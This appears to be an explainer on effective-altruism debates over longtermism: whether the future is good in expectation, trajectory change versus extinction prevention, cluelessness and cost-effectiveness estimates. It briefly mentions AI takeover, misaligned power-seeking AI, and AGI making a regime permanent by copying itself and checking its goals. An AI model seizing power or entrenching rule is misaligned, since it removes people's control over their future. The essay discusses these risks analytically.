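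Melchin favours conventional work on present problems unless a bad lock-in is near enough to influence. She did not know how likely such lock-ins were and planned to look into it soon. If she found one that people could avoid, she would probably feel differently about longtermism, and could then imagine calling herself a longtermist "when pushed".

Melchin reported no result in her later comments under the post, but she collected links there and strongly supported arguing for work on existential risks from evidence about the risks instead of from philosophy. In a later exchange about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, she supposed that half of all university-educated professionals agreed it was a big deal and asked, "What, concretely, should we do now?" Her exception applies only if there is both a serious danger and an answer to that question.

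### Making the future better instead of longer

Several commenters replied that if the future might be terrible, people have a strong reason to make it less so. They suggested work on s-risks, moral values, totalitarianism and AI alignment. Melchin had worried that a long future might require "soft totalitarianism", and one commenter answered that this made fighting totalitarianism more important. Another pointed out that even if the future is bad in expectation, its possible outcomes could vary so much that changing its course would be extremely important. A third suggested that misaligned AI could lock in vast suffering this century, which would fit Melchin's exception.

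These replies are right that her doubt counts against making extinction prevention the top priority but not against longtermism, which is only the view that improving the long-term future is a key priority. Someone who expects the future to be dreadful can accept that view, and many people with suffering-focused views do.

The three invented futures from earlier show how much the choice can matter. Longtermists use "trajectory change" to mean a lasting change in how good the future is if humanity survives. The table compares a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk with two trajectory changes, also of one percentage point each. As before, *w* is the weight on suffering relative to good.

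| Change of one percentage point | Gain at *w* = 1 | Gain at *w* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the bad future to one like today | +0.95 | +1.85 |
| From a future like today to flourishing | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| From extinction to survival | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Moving a point from the bad future to one like today gains 0.05 + 0.9*w*, which is positive for any weight *w*. Moving a point from extinction to survival gains 0.36 − 0.28*w*, because the survivors might end up in any of the three futures. The second gain is larger only for someone who gives suffering less than about a quarter of the weight they give good.

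More optimistic assumptions narrow the gap. If flourishing had a probability of 60 per cent and the bad future only 5 per cent, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would gain 0.49 at equal weights. The table also leaves out the deaths in an extinction. The gains in its first two rows are conditional on survival, so a 10 per cent risk of extinction would reduce them by a tenth.

In the original example, with equal weights, improving the trajectory could be almost twelve times as hard as preventing extinction and still do as much good. Melchin can reply that it may be harder than that, or that nobody knows how to do it.

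### Can anyone do it on purpose?

Melchin asked for examples of people who had deliberately influenced the world more than a few hundred years ahead. One commenter offered Jewish and Christian institutions, Chinese dynasties and European monarchies, but acknowledged that only a minority of such plans had worked. Another noted that the apostle Paul could not have guessed how his writing would influence people even two centuries after his death. Paul's letters clearly had a lasting effect, but for Melchin's purposes the effect also has to be good, and people have to be able to see that in advance.

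Mogensen raised a similar worry in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Extinction is permanent, but later events can easily undo changes to values and institutions unless something locks them in. However, preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if humanity survives the dangers that follow, and Melchin doubts that it will.

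Uncertainty about how to help doesn't automatically favour near-term charity. One of Melchin's commenters imagined a large asteroid heading for Earth, which some clever people thought they could stop. The sensible response would be to fund research into stopping it rather than a malaria charity. Donors could also invest their money until a lock-in seemed close. But in the asteroid case everyone knows the danger and which outcome to avoid, while someone trying to improve the values of a distant civilisation may know neither. Melchin is also wary of relying on rough estimates of expected value because, in her experience, the benefits they predict don't materialise.

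### If nobody can tell how good the future will be

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a philosophy preprint, works out what would follow from deep ignorance about the value of the future. In the weak form, people know so little that they should adjust their decisions to allow for their ignorance. In the strong form, they know nothing about how good the world will be in thousands or millions of years, so every good future is as likely as an equally extreme bad one.

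The case for the strong form relies partly on the poor record of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for 20 years and found that the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Climate and population projections rarely go much beyond a century. But some well-known arguments for preventing extinction depend on the assumption that lives will be good on average for 100 million years or more.

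If good and bad futures balance exactly, the long-term future has an expected value of zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives it saves now. The preprint applies this to a plan to spend $250 billion on health systems around the world, which would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who modelled the plan in 2017, calculated the cost of saving a year of life as

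*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, *L* is the years of life lost in each, and *R* is the 1 per cent. They set *L* at 10^16, which is ten billion people living on Earth for a million years. On five of their six estimates, a year of life cost less than $100, the preprint's figure for GiveWell's top charities.

Under strong cluelessness, *L* falls by a factor of 25,000 to 4 × 10^11, or 50 years for each of the eight billion people alive today. The cost should therefore be 25,000 times higher. The preprint's printed costs are only about 250 times higher on most estimates, apparently because the calculation leaves out *R*. The table gives both the printed costs and the costs implied by the formula.

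| Catastrophes per century | Printed cost per year of life | Cost from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $780,000 to $39 million |

The health plan beats the charities on one of six estimates according to the printed figures, but loses on all six according to the formula.

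The missing 1 per cent matters even more for weak cluelessness. The preprint starts with possible futures spread evenly between one where every life saved is good and one where every life saved is bad, then raises the probability of the better half until the health plan beats the charities on four of the six estimates. It gives the required probability as 50.1 per cent, so very slight optimism would be enough. But with *R* included, the probability would have to be about 81 per cent, because good years would have to exceed bad ones by about 31 per cent of 10^16. At 50.1 per cent, a year of life costs about $125 even on the highest estimate of the risk, 0.02 catastrophes per century, so the health plan loses to the charities on all six estimates.

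The result also depends on how many people might live. In a separate calculation, the preprint finds that for the expected value to reach the equivalent of 10^14 good lives, the probability of a good future must be 50.01 per cent if 10^18 people will live, but 100 per cent if only 10^14 will. Melchin's doubt that humanity will last very long therefore makes her doubt about the future's quality more important.

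All these cost estimates are rough. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the original model underestimates the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. The model also leaves out animals and the people whom better health systems would save from ordinary diseases.

Strong cluelessness is hard to accept fully. The earlier argument that powerful agents are more likely to want happiness than misery is weak evidence, but even weak evidence is enough to tip an exact balance between good and bad futures. And if people really knew nothing about the distant future, they couldn't tell which actions would make astronomical suffering less likely either. The preprint concludes that s-risks would still deserve attention where they overlap with existential risks, though s-risks may be harder to reduce.

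Others decline to give any estimate. In *Discussion Thread*, when people voted on whether to put preventing extinction first, David Mathers wrote "I genuinely have no idea." Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for someone who wants to benefit everyone impartially.

### How longtermists' priorities have changed

The vote was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants considered whether the next available person or donation should go to reducing the chance that all intelligent life originating on Earth goes extinct or to improving the futures in which it survives. Such life could include AI systems.

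Many who prioritized preventing extinction did so because they thought it was easier to make progress on. One wrote that improving good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Some who prioritized improving the future shared Melchin's doubt that it would be good in expectation. One participant thought preventing extinction had an expected value close to zero, since digital minds might flourish or suffer, but that raising their moral status would help in any future that contained them.

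In the symposium, MacAskill argued that other people would pay to prevent extinction anyway. The US government values a life at around $10 million when deciding how much to spend on safety. At that rate, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans should be worth over $1 trillion to them. Others objected that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. MacAskill also recalled that preventing an AI takeover once seemed almost impossible to work on, but dozens of organisations now work on it. This is evidence that people can find work to do on a neglected problem, but Melchin would still want to know whether that work has lasting effects.

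MacAskill thought lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises a paper in which MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the case for looking beyond existential risk. Maxipok is Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this principle makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think many futures will fall in between, because groups with different values will probably divide up the available resources.

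They imagine a world government that would reduce extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero but permanently impose authoritarian rule, making the future 5 per cent worse. This would lower the expected value from 99 to 95 if the future is otherwise worth 100, and from −99 to −105 if it is otherwise worth −100. Someone can therefore oppose the government without knowing whether the future is good.

MacAskill and Assadi also describe how a lock-in could happen soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and so still be in power when AGI could make the regime permanent.

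Melchin wanted to investigate this sort of possibility, but her exception is narrower than their concern. They would count a slightly worse division of space among rival groups as a serious loss, whereas she would care only if the result was little or no better than today's world.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes longtermists turning towards other dangers, especially a small group of people using AI to seize extreme power. She suggests this is because AI alignment has proved more promising than some expected, AI has advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan but too fast to give governments much time to respond, and American government is in worse shape than people had foreseen. She also suspects social causes, such as the wider appeal of opposing concentrated power. She is inclined to give such dangers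 somewhat more priority than before, but worries that she is partly following the mood.

Hutchinson does not attribute the shift towards worrying about powerful humans to doubts like Melchin's. When the commenter Matthew Rendall suggested that longtermists had become less sure survival was desirable, she replied that they had discussed s-risks and wild-animal suffering for years. She added that the strongest arguments about s-risks concern misaligned AI, so they would not explain this shift.

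MacAskill replied to Melchin that he saw a less than 1 per cent chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

The low figure is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. MacAskill thinks AI systems that took power from humanity would settle space themselves, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. Mogensen had argued in the symposium that such a species was very unlikely to appear. MacAskill had tentatively given a 1 to 5 per cent chance there of a mass extinction this century from which intelligent life never recovers.

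An event might have enormous effects that nobody could foresee or control, so the high figure is not the chance that someone could improve the outcome. MacAskill accepts that the chance of an event with predictable effects is lower, though "not by enough" to change his view. Melchin would need a number for this lower chance, but MacAskill doesn't give one.

MacAskill also reported a survey from a February 2026 summit on existential security. Asked where to send a highly capable person who could work on anything, respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned, power-seeking AI second, and preventing biological catastrophes fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably unrepresentative. He estimated that AI safety still received ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentrated human power,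 after allowing for quality. Respondents may have wanted to correct that imbalance without thinking that concentrated human power was the bigger problem overall.

### Why doubt is no reason to welcome extinction

If the future is bad in expectation, it may seem to follow that people should try to cause extinction. In *Discussion Thread*, John Salter wrote that the far future seemed "net negative on average" and that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Greg Colbourn asked why Salter should not then work to increase the risk. Salter replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Michael St Jules pointed out that someone with Salter's view could argue publicly against work to prevent extinction without breaking any such rule.

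Almost any likely extinction would kill billions of people. Melchin cares about that harm, so she has a reason to prevent extinction even if she gives the lost future no weight. An attempt to cause extinction could also fail, leaving survivors in a poorer and more violent world.

People who doubt the value of the future should also doubt their own moral views. Many moral theories forbid killing people to prevent possible suffering later, even if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Tremlett, who organised the debate, thought that most, but not all, moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk.

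Cooperation is another reason not to work towards extinction. Most people surveyed in the United States and China think extinction would be bad, and Melchin wants to give weight to what others value on reflection. Anyone who worked towards extinction would impose one disputed forecast on all of them. Working towards extinction would also be self-defeating for people who care most about suffering, since they need allies to prevent it. The same concern for cooperation limits trajectory change. One participant in the debate worried that capturing 5 per cent more of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5 per cent less for everyone else.

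People can do much of the practical work without agreeing about the value of survival. The forum user jackva objected to the debate week partly because few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims. Hutchinson gives two examples of work that serves both. Pausing AI development would allow more time to prepare for many risks, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could help them reveal dangers of either kind before it was too late.
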